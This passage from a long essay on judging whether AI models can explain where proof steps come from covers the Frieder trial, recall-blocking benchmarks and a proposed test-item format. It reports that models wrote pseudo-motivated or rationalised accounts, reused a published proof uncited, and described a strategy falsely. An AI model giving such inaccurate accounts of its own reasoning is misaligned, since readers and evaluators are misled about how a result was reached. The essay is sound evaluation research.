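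The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three months later, is the obvious candidate. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the zeros of interest lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by the time of the announcement, AI had already proved that these zeros lie within 3/8 of that line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of how he and Claude found the full proof, which shows unusually clearly where some of its steps came from.

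The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, who dealt with an easier version of the hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers. His argument uses multiplicity, which counts how many times over a function is zero at the same point. Multiplicity is easy to work with for functions because one can differentiate them, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which stands in for one extra zero. It proposed a chain of length √X to study primes up to size X, a suggestion that Alpöge said would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

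This account explains what the chain is for and traces it to an analogy with Stepanov's argument. It explains the chain's length less well, since Alpöge offers only the question "what else could it be?" By Morris's definition, that would be enough for a reader with Alpöge's toolkit and for very few others.

The account is mixed evidence on whether models can sense which ideas are worth trying. Alpöge writes that he set the direction by choosing to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and finding the right setting in which to apply them. He says Claude then far outpaced him and made tens of suggestions as striking as the length of the chain. A model that was just trying everything would be unlikely to produce so many good ideas in the six weeks his timeline covers. However, this is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that built the model, and he doesn't say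 how many suggestions failed.

The proof was a surprise. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished expert Go players in 2016. It is too early to say whether the proof's ideas will come to seem natural. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett also cites Terence Tao's distinction between a theorem's first proof and its right proof, which mathematicians may take much longer to find. Alpöge expects massive simplifications. Nobody can judge the proof by the last part of Gowers's standard until somebody makes those simplifications and explains where the remaining steps come from.

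## The 2024 trial with o1-preview and Llama 3.2

In a December 2024 paper, Frieder and colleagues asked two language models to write motivated proofs of five elementary theorems, and then to judge whether other proofs were motivated. This appears to be the only published trial of its kind. The models were o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Both are long obsolete, but the researchers wanted to learn whether a language model could work with the concept of a motivated proof at all, not which model was best.

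### Five theorems that call for a witness

The researchers chose five elementary theorems whose proofs need a construction that isn't entirely obvious. Two are Cantor's theorem and the theorem that 1 + x has an inverse if x is nilpotent. The other three also require finding an object with a given property.

One theorem is that, for every n, there is a set of n natural numbers that produces only 2n − 1 different sums when we add each member to itself and to every other member. The conventional one-sentence proof names the set {1, 2, …, n}, whose sums run from 2 to 2n.

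The motivated proof starts with an unknown set and puts its members in order. With three numbers a < b < c, there are two ways to climb from the smallest sum to the largest, replacing one number at a time with the next:

a + a < a + b < a + c < b + c < c + c

a + a < a + b < b + b < b + c < c + c

Each list contains five different sums in increasing order. If the set produces only five sums, the two lists must be identical, so their middle entries are equal. Hence a + c = 2b, which puts b halfway between a and c. The same comparison for n numbers shows that they must be equally spaced, and any equally spaced set works. This derivation finds every set with the property, whereas the one-sentence proof gives one example for each n.

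Another theorem is that some polynomial P with rational coefficients satisfies P(n) = 0 + 1 + … + n for every n. The conventional proof starts with the formula n(n + 1)/2 and verifies it by induction. To find the formula instead, we notice that the sum has n + 1 terms, none larger than n, so it is at most n² + n. P therefore has degree at most 2, and we can write it as a₀ + a₁n + a₂n². For n = 0, 1 and 2 the sums are 0, 1 and 3, which gives a₀ = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = 1/2. We then prove the formula for every n by induction.

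The last theorem is about Euler's totient function φ(n), which counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. It says that φ(n)/n can come as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. For a permitted distance ε from 1, the conventional proof takes n to be the smallest prime above 1/ε. The motivated proof first writes φ(n)/n as a product, with one factor 1 − 1/p for each prime p that divides n. For n = 12, this is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) = 1/3. Every factor is less than 1, so to keep the product large, we want as few factors as possible, which suggests choosing an n with only one prime factor p. The ratio is then 1 − 1/p, which exceeds 1 − ε exactly when p is greater than 1/ε.

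### Twenty answers, with one chance to repair each

The two models each attempted all five theorems with two different prompts, which gave 20 first answers. The first prompt defined a motivated proof and included motivated proofs of the other four theorems. The second prompt added unmotivated proofs of those four for contrast. If an answer failed, the researchers pointed out the unmotivated step and asked the model once to fix it.

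This helped a lot, since noticing that a step needs an explanation is a large part of the skill. Frieder and colleagues describe the results in words, without a full tally, and don't report which successes came only after a repair.

In most answers, the model showed some grasp of the idea by not simply announcing a witness. The models did best on the totient theorem, where o1-preview produced a motivated proof both times and Llama once. Llama also wrote an acceptable proof for the polynomial, and o1-preview wrote one for the nilpotent element. Neither model produced a sufficiently motivated proof of Cantor's theorem or of the theorem about sums. o1-preview seemed to do better than Llama on most of the theorems.

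Cantor's theorem is by far the most famous of the five, and there were already published explanations of where the set in its proof comes from. If the models had been reciting such explanations, it should have been one of their easier tasks. The totient theorem is more obscure, but its proof is easier to motivate, because anyone who simplifies the ratio has found most of it. For these two models, the difficulty of motivating the proof may have mattered more than the theorem's fame, though five theorems are only weak evidence for this.

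The unmotivated examples in the second prompt seemed to improve the answers slightly, but they also made the models more likely to disguise an unexplained step. The slight improvement could easily be chance, because there was only one first answer per model for each theorem and prompt.

### Two bad accounts of Cantor's set

Frieder and colleagues use the term pseudo-motivation for these disguised steps, where the text before a step seems to explain its origin but doesn't lead to it. They give an example from o1-preview's attempt at Cantor's theorem, where the task is to find a subset of X that the function f doesn't assign to any member of X.

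The answer begins sensibly by stating this goal and proposing to look at how the members of X relate to their assigned subsets. It continues, "An important question arises: Does x belong to its own image f(x)?" It then sorts the members of X into those that belong to their assigned subsets and those that don't. The latter make up Cantor's set, so the proof is nearly finished.

The hard part of the theorem is thinking to ask that question, and the answer gives no reason for asking it. We could ask many other questions about how members relate to their subsets, such as whether f(x) is empty or whether two members have the same subset. A reader can see that the question sorts the members into two groups, but not why anyone would want those groups.

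One more sentence would have fixed the answer, by explaining that a set missed by f has to differ from f(x) for every x, and that the obvious place to make them differ is at x itself. o1-preview may have worked this out, but OpenAI hid the chain of thought that the model produced before answering, so the researchers could assess only what it included in the answer.

Llama's attempt is worse, and more revealing. It starts with the wrong goal, finding a subset Y that the function φ does assign to some x. It then asserts both that x belongs to φ(x) and that it doesn't. For the second claim, it argues that φ(x) would otherwise contain at least two elements, x and φ(x), which confuses a set with one of its members. It infers from this that Y should contain some but not all members of X, and in particular not x. The next line correctly defines Y as the set of all x that don't belong to φ(x).

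Frieder and colleagues point out that the two contradictory claims have no basis, and that if both were true, the contradiction would make the rest of the proof unnecessary. The inference about Y is also false. If φ assigns the empty set to every member of X, then no member belongs to its assigned set, so Y is all of X. If φ assigns to each member the set containing only that member, Y is empty. The argument therefore arrives at a condition that Cantor's set doesn't always meet, but then introduces that set.

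A solver working from those premises would have no reason to arrive at that formula, and Llama could not have copied it from the prompt, which contained only proofs of the other four theorems. The researchers consider the answer consistent with a model that had seen the result in training, didn't fully understand it, and tried to rationalize it afterwards. The answer is a much clearer sign of recall than o1-preview's unexplained question, which a mathematician who knew the derivation well could also have written.

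### Judging one proof at a time

To test models on many more theorems, researchers would need a model that can judge whether a proof is motivated, so Frieder and colleagues tested whether the same two models could do this. They also saw recognising motivated proofs as an easier step towards writing them.

For each theorem, the trial used a motivated and an unmotivated proof written by people, and an unmotivated proof that Llama had written when asked for a motivated one. The Llama proofs served as decoys because they had the style of a motivated proof without the substance. For the three theorems with an acceptable machine-written motivated proof, the trial also included the best one. Each model judged each of the 18 proofs three times.

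Before the test, the researchers corrected minor mathematical errors in the proofs and removed opening and closing sentences that contained the phrase "motivated proof". The prompt included the definition and one labelled proof of each kind for each of the other four theorems. The table gives the number of correct judgements. Its last two rows show the results of a later test on pairs of proofs.

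| Task | o1-preview | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept a motivated proof written by a person | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Accept a motivated proof written by a model | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Reject an unmotivated proof written by a person | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Reject a decoy | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Pick the motivated proof over a person's unmotivated one | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Pick the motivated proof over a decoy | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

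Judging proofs singly, o1-preview accepted all 24 motivated proofs and rejected 28 of the 30 unmotivated ones, counting each attempt separately. Llama accepted 22 of 24 but rejected only 11 of 30, so its approval meant little. (At least one copy of the detailed results shows Llama rejecting the conventional proof about nilpotent elements three times out of three. The totals for both the row and the column require that figure to be zero.)

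Frieder and colleagues suggest that the decoys misled Llama because they were long and chatty, like the motivated proofs. They recommend that larger tests give the unmotivated proofs these features too. This is good advice, but length and chattiness can't fully explain Llama's results, because Llama also accepted the conventional proof of Cantor's theorem on all three attempts, and that proof is short and not chatty. Llama had also written every decoy itself, and judge models tend to favour answers in their own style. Decoys written by o1-preview would have helped to separate these explanations.

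Surface features could also have helped the judges. In all five pairs of human-written proofs, the motivated one is longer. Four of the five motivated proofs begin by writing the object in a general form with unknown parts, two of them in almost the same words. The labelled examples in the prompt had the same features, so a judge could have learned to look for length or a familiar opening without following the mathematics. The perfect scores on human-written proofs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The decoys are a better test, and both of o1-preview's mistakes were on decoys.

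The judges also had little chance to catch bad mathematics, because the researchers had chosen correct proofs and fixed the errors. An account with contradictory claims, like Llama's derivation of Cantor's set, would have tested whether the judges could spot errors.

### Choosing between two proofs

In a second test, the researchers showed a model two proofs of the same theorem, told it that exactly one was motivated, and asked which. o1-preview chose correctly 43 times out of 48 and Llama 37 times. Frieder and colleagues conclude that choosing between two proofs is easier for models than judging one on its own.

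To check this, we need to know what score to expect from a judge that gets no benefit from the comparison. Suppose it accepts a motivated proof with probability a and rejects an unmotivated one with probability r. Shown a pair, it judges each proof separately and guesses if both verdicts are the same. It is right whenever both verdicts are right, and half the time when only one is, so its chance of choosing correctly is

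ar + ½[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r] = ½(a + r)

Applying this to each pair, with the rates from the first test, predicts 30.5 correct choices for Llama and 46.5 for o1-preview. Llama made 6.5 more correct choices than predicted and o1-preview made 3.5 fewer, so only Llama benefited. It makes sense that Llama, which tended to approve of everything, would do better when it had to reject one proof, and that o1-preview had little to gain because it already judged single proofs almost perfectly.

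The nilpotent theorem accounts for most of the remaining errors, with 10 of Llama's 11 wrong choices and 3 of o1-preview's 5. Without it, Llama would have scored 35 out of 36 and o1-preview 34, which would reverse their ranking.

Llama preferred the human-written unmotivated proof of this theorem in all six attempts. That proof states the inverse, 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹, and checks it "by the formula for summing geometric progressions". Readers who know that 1/(1 + x) expands as 1 − x + x² − … could reasonably take the mention of this formula as explaining where the inverse came from. By Morris's definition, the proof may well be motivated for them.

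The human-written motivated proof also contains a sign error that might have counted against it. It requires each coefficient to equal the one before and then concludes that the coefficients alternate in sign. But the error can't fully explain Llama's choice, because Llama made the same choice when the alternative was o1-preview's motivated proof.

When a judge compares two proofs, its choice can also depend on which comes first. A judge that always chose the first proof would score 100% if the motivated one always came first, and 50% if the order were balanced. Frieder and colleagues warn that models can be sensitive to order, and recommend varying the order of both the proofs being compared and the examples in the prompt. They don't report how large the effect was. A later test could show the judge every pair in both orders and count how often its choice changes.

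### How much weight the scores can bear

The 30 judgements behind a score such as 28 out of 30 come from only 10 proofs, each judged three times. The repeated judgements tended to agree, so they provide less information than 30 independent ones would. Llama gave the same verdict on all three attempts for 7 of the 10 unmotivated proofs. If each attempt had independently had an 11 in 30 chance of rejection, which was Llama's overall rate, this would be expected for only about 3. Repeating a proof shows whether a model judges it consistently, but it is a poor substitute for testing more proofs.

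A benchmark depends on how well its judge would do on other theorems, and the trial had only five theorems from which to estimate that. A judge that could handle just 55% of theorems would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all five right.

The theorems were also similar, since proving each one requires finding an object with a stated property. But not every puzzling step introduces such an object. In the proof of the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, for example, a reader can see what the rescaling does but not why anyone would think of it, and the trial included no steps like this.

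The labels also need more support. The researchers wrote the human proofs, decided which machine proofs counted as motivated, and scored the judges against those decisions. They chose proofs they considered clear examples of each kind, so the scores don't show how the judges would handle borderline cases. They also give no figures for how often independent mathematicians would agree with the labels. Gowers, who co-wrote the paper, later acknowledged that "motivated proof" means different things to different people, which is partly why he wants moderators for his database.

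Even the clear examples are open to dispute. The proof about sums that was labelled unmotivated takes {1, 2, …, n} without explanation. But the rules that Gowers proposed nine months later let a solver try the simplest object of the required kind, and {1, 2, …, n} is surely the simplest set of n natural numbers. By that standard, the one-sentence proof is motivated, yet both models received full marks for rejecting it on every attempt.

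None of this affects the two excerpts about Cantor's set, because anyone can read them and see what is wrong. They show that pseudo-motivation and unsound rationalization both occurred in 2024. How often current models do either is unknown. A later version of the paper by Frieder and colleagues has a new abstract, which still recommends motivated proofs but mentions no further results. In the talk *A Roadmap for Math Copilots*, Frieder (2025) called for people to take part in a new benchmark named BeyondProof, but no results from it seem to have appeared.

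Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a model from 2025 or 2026. Anyone who does will need new theorems, because the paper's appendix prints all ten human-written proofs with their labels, and newer models may have trained on it.

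## Other tests of recall, and what they miss

Most researchers who want to separate reasoning from recall change the problem so that remembering an old proof helps less. They don't ask models where their steps came from. We can compare their methods on one easy theorem, that every odd number is the difference of two squares. The usual proof is the identity 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² − k², which we can find by factorising x² − y² and writing 2k + 1 as 1 × (2k + 1). A model that remembers the identity but not how to find it can still pass several of the tests below.

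### Familiar problems in disguise

One method removes the names that might trigger a memory. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, applied it to the Natural Number Game, a tutorial in which players build arithmetic in Lean from a few axioms. Its 68 theorems suit this method because everything a model needs to prove them fits in one prompt. Li scrambled the name of every definition, operation, axiom and theorem, so a model could no longer tell from the word "add" that an operation was addition.

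Li controlled the amount of scrambling with a noise level λ, replacing each character with probability λ²·⁵ and inserting and deleting others at lower rates. This replaces fewer than 2% of characters at λ = 0.2, about 28% at 0.6, and all of them at 1. Five models from 2024 and 2025 attempted every theorem five times at each of six noise levels, and Lean checked the proofs.

All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled theorems, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer of them. The success rates of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, didn't change significantly, and Li concludes that these success rates don't depend on the names. But with only five runs at each level, the test could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy. GPT-5's p-value was 0.086, so if scrambling had no effect, chance would produce variation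 this large only about 9% of the time.

A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The model may have relied on familiar names, or it may find gibberish hard to handle, and Lean rejects a proof over one miscopied character. The same doubt applies to *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), which rewrote questions in logically equivalent but less direct forms. For example, it replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and gave a key to each planet's number. Average scores were 40.54% to 49.37% lower than on the original questions. But the planet version would also take more work for someone who had never seen either version, so a fair test would need to measure how much the rewording slows people down.

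Scrambling leaves the structure of a problem intact. Written without subtraction, the theorem about odd numbers states that for every k there are x and y with x² = y² + 2k + 1. A model that works out from the axioms which symbol means addition and which means multiplication can still recall the solution x = k + 1 and y = k. Li acknowledges this weakness but reports that no model tried to translate the symbols back or mentioned ordinary arithmetic. This is only weak evidence against recall, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

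Changing the mathematics is a harder test than changing the names. If we replace "odd number" with "even number", the theorem becomes false, since 6 is not a difference of two squares. A model that imitates the old proof too closely may "prove" it anyway. If we instead replace "odd number" with "multiple of 4", the theorem is true, because 4k = (k + 1)² − (k − 1)². The remembered identity helps here only if the model adds the identities for 2k + 1 and 2k − 1.

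We could also ask a model for every way to write 45 as a difference of two squares. The identity gives only 23² − 22². The factorisations 3 × 15 and 5 × 9 give the others, 9² − 6² and 7² − 2². This question tests whether the model can use the method behind the identity, and a program can mark the answer. The model could also find all three by trying every square up to 22², so larger numbers would make a better test.

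### Problems with no published proof

An altered theorem usually resembles others in the training data. To avoid this, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the ten questions in *First Proof* from their own unpublished research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had never presented the answers online or in a talk. In February 2026, they published the questions with encrypted answers and invited anyone to attempt the questions before 13 February, when they released the solutions.

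The researchers had first tried about 20 questions on commercial models and kept only those for which the models turned up no earlier answer. This carried a small risk of a leak because, even with data sharing for training turned off, Google kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The researchers didn't grade the answers formally or call the set a benchmark. Scientific American described the pilot's results as mixed, with the companies' internal systems far ahead of their public models.

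The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help for the systems. Thirty mathematicians reviewed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the problems. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

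Even a new problem can sometimes be solved by recalling a related proof and adapting it, as another example shows. Richard Schwartz had recently solved a famous problem about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he asked a related question about surfaces built from triangles that may stretch and shrink. He noted in advance that a solver would need either to find a new proof or to recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do this fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years.

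Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. One followed the paper line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. Recognising that an argument works in a new setting takes some mathematical ability, though much less than finding the argument.

We can do the same with the theorem about odd numbers. Consider numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. If a is odd and b is even, then a + bi is always a difference of two squares, because it equals 2z + 1 for some z of the same form, and 2z + 1 = (z + 1)² − z². For example, 3 + 2i = (2 + i)² − (1 + i)². Even if nobody had asked about this case before, a model that remembered the identity for odd numbers would only have to change a letter to prove it.

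Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow Terence Tao in describing contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the training data, and towards the other, the model combines known results in ways that can count as genuine research. The systems in First Proof's second round did best on problems that resembled published ones. According to 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news report on the results, Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature but not necessarily harder.

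Systems improved quickly. First Proof (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten problems in the third round. ProofCouncil, a program that calls GPT-6 Astra and other models repeatedly and checks their work, solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three systems solved four, three and none, and that three of the five systems could search the web. Even when a problem's proof is unpublished, a search can find a closely related proof that the model doesn't remember.

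The referees gave most weight to whether a proof was correct, so a solution could pass with a poor explanation of its ideas. In the second round, one referee called a solution to a problem in computability theory essentially flawless, even though its description of the strategy was "at worst simply a false description of what's going on". The technical details were right, and the proof didn't depend on the description. A grader of motivated proofs would have had to treat the description as a serious fault.

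In the third round, the referees scored exposition separately. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, although the system did well on correctness. But a proof can be clearly written and still lack motivation.

First Proof did collect some information about how the human solutions were found. Before the second round's tests, each contributor wrote a short statement about the novelty, strategy and difficulty of their solution. Sucharit Sarkar's problem was to determine whether a certain space, assembled from cells, is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point. Sarkar and his collaborators proved a weak form of contractibility in about an hour. They spent two or three more hours trying to extend the proof, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. This account gives some idea of where the counterexample came from, but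 the referees were not instructed to look for anything similar in the models' solutions.

### One missing step

Research problems take a lot of work to produce and grade, so some researchers test a single step at a time. In *Mask-Proof*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) hide one formula in a published proof and ask a model to restore it. They collected 403 preprints from August to October 2025, recent enough to reduce the risk that models had trained on them, and extracted 835 theorems with proofs. After filtering and checks by mathematicians, 292 hidden steps remained. The model gets the theorem, the rest of the proof and any definitions it needs, and a judge model decides whether its formula is equivalent to the original. Scores for 17 models ranged from 8.1% for Qwen3-14B to 63.3% for GPT-5.2.

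The results depend heavily on which step the researchers hide. When they chose steps at random, Qwen3-14B's score rose to 50.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 29.0% to 74.4%, level with its reasoning version, which had been 20 points ahead on the carefully chosen steps. The surrounding text often reveals the hidden step. In a study of 30 proofs, Zhang and colleagues found that models could use shortcuts to restore 77.9% of algebraic manipulations and 52.9% of the steps that apply a lemma or theorem.

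Filling even a well-chosen gap requires much less of a model than writing a whole proof, because somebody else has already planned the proof. The researchers also hid steps in solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems for which expert grades already existed. OpenAI's o3 restored the missing formula 52.9% of the time, but had earned only 20.5% of the available marks when it had to write the proofs itself. Seven models ranked in a similar order on both measures, so restoring steps is a reasonable way to compare models.

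Some of the hidden steps are witnesses. In one case, the theorem requires a pair of matrices with a particular property, and the original proof states them without showing how they were found. A model that has never seen the paper has to work them out from the definition, which may take the same reasoning as a motivated proof. However, the hidden text contains only formulas, so the judge gives a correct answer the same mark whether the model derived it, guessed it or remembered it. For the theorem about odd numbers, the question might be "Let x = ___ and y = ___. Then x² − y² = 2k + 1." A model that remembers the identity will fill in the blanks immediately.

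*ProofGap* (2026) uses a formal version of this test. The model receives the facts available at one point in a proof and the next statement to prove, and has to supply a derivation that a proof checker accepts. For some items, *ProofGap* also releases a note on the strategy that the original solution used at that point. These notes are for later studies, and are neither shown to the models nor used in scoring. Researchers could test whether models understand what a step has to accomplish by asking them for the strategy and comparing their answers with the notes.

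### Logic without mathematical content

Another way to block recall is to remove the mathematical subject matter. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that include writing proofs, checking them and restoring missing parts. Most use propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". The rules of the proof language fit in a short prompt, and the statements are just letters, so there are no famous theorems to remember.

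In one task, an algorithm generated 400 problems, most with no more than three different letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 solved 49% and GPT-4.1 solved 35%. On MATH-500, a competition benchmark that some models had partly memorized, the three models scored within four points of each other. Contamination may explain the closer scores on MATH-500, but they could also be close because nearly every model does well on it, which leaves little room for differences in ability to show.

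ProofGrid blocks recall of theorems, but a model can still use general techniques it has learned, such as assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. A greater limitation is that propositional logic can't express the theorem about odd numbers, which is a claim about all whole numbers and the existence of two squares. ProofGrid also has tasks of deriving one equation from others. Such a task could be to prove (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1 from the laws of arithmetic, but the question would already contain the witness, k + 1 and k, so the model wouldn't have to find it.

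Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that Gemini 2.5 Pro described a sound strategy for a long logical formula but failed to carry it out because it split a chain of "and" statements in the wrong place. An ordinary checker would have rejected the whole proof, so the researchers modified theirs to forgive minor slips of this kind. In the First Proof solution with the false description, the proof was better than the explanation. Graders therefore need to score the two separately.

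### Explaining a finished proof

Researchers can also give a model a correct proof and ask it to explain the reasoning. *ProofTeller* (2025) does this with formal proofs about biology, drones and recipes. The model picks out the key steps, summarizes the argument and writes a short message for a particular kind of user. Models tended to choose steps close to the conclusion instead of the most informative ones. In a small study, people rated explanations that used those late steps as less suitable.

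These proofs aren't mathematical, but the same bias would be a problem when explaining the motivation for a mathematical proof, because the key step is often near the beginning. Pólya's proof of Carleman's inequality opens with its strangest step, and almost everything after it is calculation. A model that concentrated on the last few lines would explain how the sum works out but not where the multipliers came from.

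ProofTeller gives the model the proof, so it doesn't test recall. It comes closest to testing whether the model understands what a step is for. Given the one-line proof about odd numbers, a model could pick out the identity as the key step and explain that it expresses an odd number as a difference of two squares. It could do so without remembering the theorem or knowing how to find k + 1 and k.

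### Where asking for an origin helps

The table compares these methods with a motivated-proof test. The last column shows how a model would do on the theorem about odd numbers if it remembered only the identity from the proof.

| Test | Recall it blocks | Recall it lets through | Result with the identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled names | Memories triggered by familiar words | Proofs that the model recognises by their structure | Passes if it can identify the operations |
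| Altered statement | Exact repetition of the old proof | Proofs of close relatives | Finds one of the three ways to write 45 |
| New problem | Whole proofs | Published arguments that carry over | Solves the version with a + bi |
| Missing step | Whole proofs, if the source is new to the model | Well-known formulas | Fills in k + 1 and k |
| Abstract logic | Known theorems | General techniques | Gets no help, but has no witness to find |
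| Explaining a given proof | None, since the proof is supplied | Published commentary | Passes by reading the proof |
| Motivated proof | A witness without an explanation | Published explanations | Fails unless it can reconstruct the factorisation |

For this theorem, the motivated proof isn't much harder than the other tests. A model that recalls k + 1 and k can work backwards to the factorisation from their difference, 1, and their sum, 2k + 1. Asking the model to write 45 as a difference of two squares in every possible way tests nearly the same understanding, and the answer is much easier to mark.

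An account of a step's origin is more informative when the witness is easy to remember but hard to find. Pólya's (n + 1)ⁿ is a good example. A model that knows the proof can restore the expression when it is hidden and can still use it when every variable is renamed. But to explain where it came from, the model has to connect it with the failed first attempt at the inequality. A theorem whose proof is equally well known, but has no published account of how it was found, would be an even better test.

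Motivated proofs are also useful for comparing models that can't yet solve research problems. In First Proof's third round, the system built on an open-weight model solved none of the ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems posed or collected by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four systems solved none, so the results don't show which of those four reasons best. Examiners can ask for motivated proofs of much easier theorems and choose the difficulty to suit the models.

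For the strongest models, a new problem is better evidence of reasoning than a motivated proof. If a system can solve nine unpublished research problems out of ten, a good explanation of Cantor's set adds almost nothing to the case that it can reason. But suitable problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year, and the organizers can't reuse a problem after publishing it.

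Examiners could also combine the two by asking where the key step in a solution to a new problem came from. Schwartz's proof depends on finding two line segments whose images are perpendicular and lie in the same plane. Examiners could have asked the three successful systems why they looked for such a pair. A system might have invented a reason, but the honest answer was that a published proof does the same.

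## Choosing theorems and writing reference proofs

To ask at scale where the steps of a proof came from, examiners need a collection of theorems, each with a good account to compare answers against. Frieder and colleagues recommend pairing a motivated and an unmotivated proof of each theorem, but nobody seems to have published a full format for a test item. The format proposed below builds on their pairs and tries to avoid the problems of the 2024 trial.

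### What a test item contains

Suppose we join every two of five points with a line, which makes ten lines. The theorem is that we can colour each line red or blue so that no three of the points form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. Gowers uses a version of this fact when he discusses the colouring problem that OpenAI's model solved in August 2026.

The conventional proof numbers the points 1 to 5 around a circle, colours a line red if it joins neighbours, and colours the rest blue. The red lines form a single loop through all five points, and so do the blue lines, in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. A loop through five points contains no triangle, so the proof is complete.

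To find the colouring instead, we ask what a successful one must look like.

1. A triangle with a corner at P uses two of the lines at P and the line joining their far ends, so we start with the four lines at P.
2. Suppose three of them are red and lead to A, B and C. A red line between any two of A, B and C would complete a red triangle, so all three lines between them must be blue. But then they form a blue triangle.
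3. No point can therefore have three lines of the same colour. Each point has four lines, so two are red and two are blue.
4. If we follow the red lines from any point, we must eventually return to it, because every point has exactly two. A loop of three points would be a red triangle, and a loop of four would leave the fifth point with no red lines. The red loop must pass through all five points, which gives the colouring above.

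The table shows how this theorem would look as a test item.

| Part | In the five-point item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The colouring exists | Standard practice |
| Context | Counting and proof by cases, but no theorems about colourings | Morris's definition |
| Conventional proof | Red for neighbours, blue for the rest | Frieder and colleagues |
| Motivated reference proofs | The derivation above, and any other sound one | Frieder and colleagues; *Examples of motivated proofs* for allowing several |
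| Steps to explain | The choice of the loop | New proposal |
| Decoys | Friendly, detailed text that doesn't lead to the loop | Frieder and colleagues |

The context has to include rules of thumb as well as theorems. For instance, Gowers observes that mathematicians who don't know the principle about almost all values are usually bad at noticing when the Baire category theorem applies.

Naming the steps that need explaining makes the task more manageable than it would be under Morris's definition, which requires every step to be clear. A model shouldn't lose credit for failing to explain why it expanded a bracket.

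Examiners would also have to decide whether to show the model the conventional proof. It seems better to show it, since every model then has to explain the same step and gains nothing from remembering the witness. Frieder and colleagues argue that turning an unmotivated proof into a motivated one still takes reasoning and a deeper understanding of the proof. But the test then no longer measures whether the model could have found the step without seeing it.

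### Which theorems are worth including

A good item has a witness or lemma that is easy to check but hard to guess. Only 12 of the 1,024 possible colourings of the ten lines work. A computer can try every colouring in an instant, so a correct one is no evidence of reasoning. But a brute-force search doesn't show why the red lines should form a loop.

Theorems with routine proofs make poor test items because they leave the model nothing to explain. A theorem is also unsuitable if the simplest candidate works, as in the trial's theorem about sums.

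Gowers distinguishes between how hard an argument is to follow and how hard it is to motivate. The theorem that a continuous image of a compact set is compact can be hard for a beginner to follow because its definitions are abstract. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already do. Once we write this out, though, the proof is easy to motivate because it involves few choices. We take a cover of the image by open sets and pull it back to the original set, where the sets are still open by continuity. Since the original set is compact, finitely many of these cover it, and the corresponding sets cover the image.

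Most items should have proofs that are easy to follow but hard to motivate. A few that are hard to follow but easy to motivate, like the compactness theorem, would be useful as controls. If a model fails those too, the trouble is probably with the mathematics and not with explaining where ideas come from.

Frieder and colleagues distinguish between how abstract a problem is and how ingenious its proof is. Problems with little abstraction but a lot of ingenuity would suit this test best, because more people are qualified to check them. Examiners could then try the problems on models of varying ability and remove any that all the models pass or all fail, since those can't be used to rank the models.

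The collection also needs more variety than the 2024 trial, where one method was enough for most of the theorems. Gowers's August 2026 list of eight ways to find an example could supply labels for the theorems, so that no single method dominates. One of his illustrations is a 1981 result by Gluskin, who wanted two n-dimensional spaces whose notions of length differ as much as possible. A suitable measure of the difference can't exceed n, but for the best-known spaces it is only about √n. Gluskin chose both spaces at random and showed that the difference is then very likely to be proportional to n. A good account would explain that a random choice is worth trying because the familiar spaces all give too small a difference.

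Gowers's list covers only examples, so the collection would need extra labels for other puzzling steps, such as a lemma that splits a proof in two, a rescaling, or a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction than the original.

### The cap-set proof

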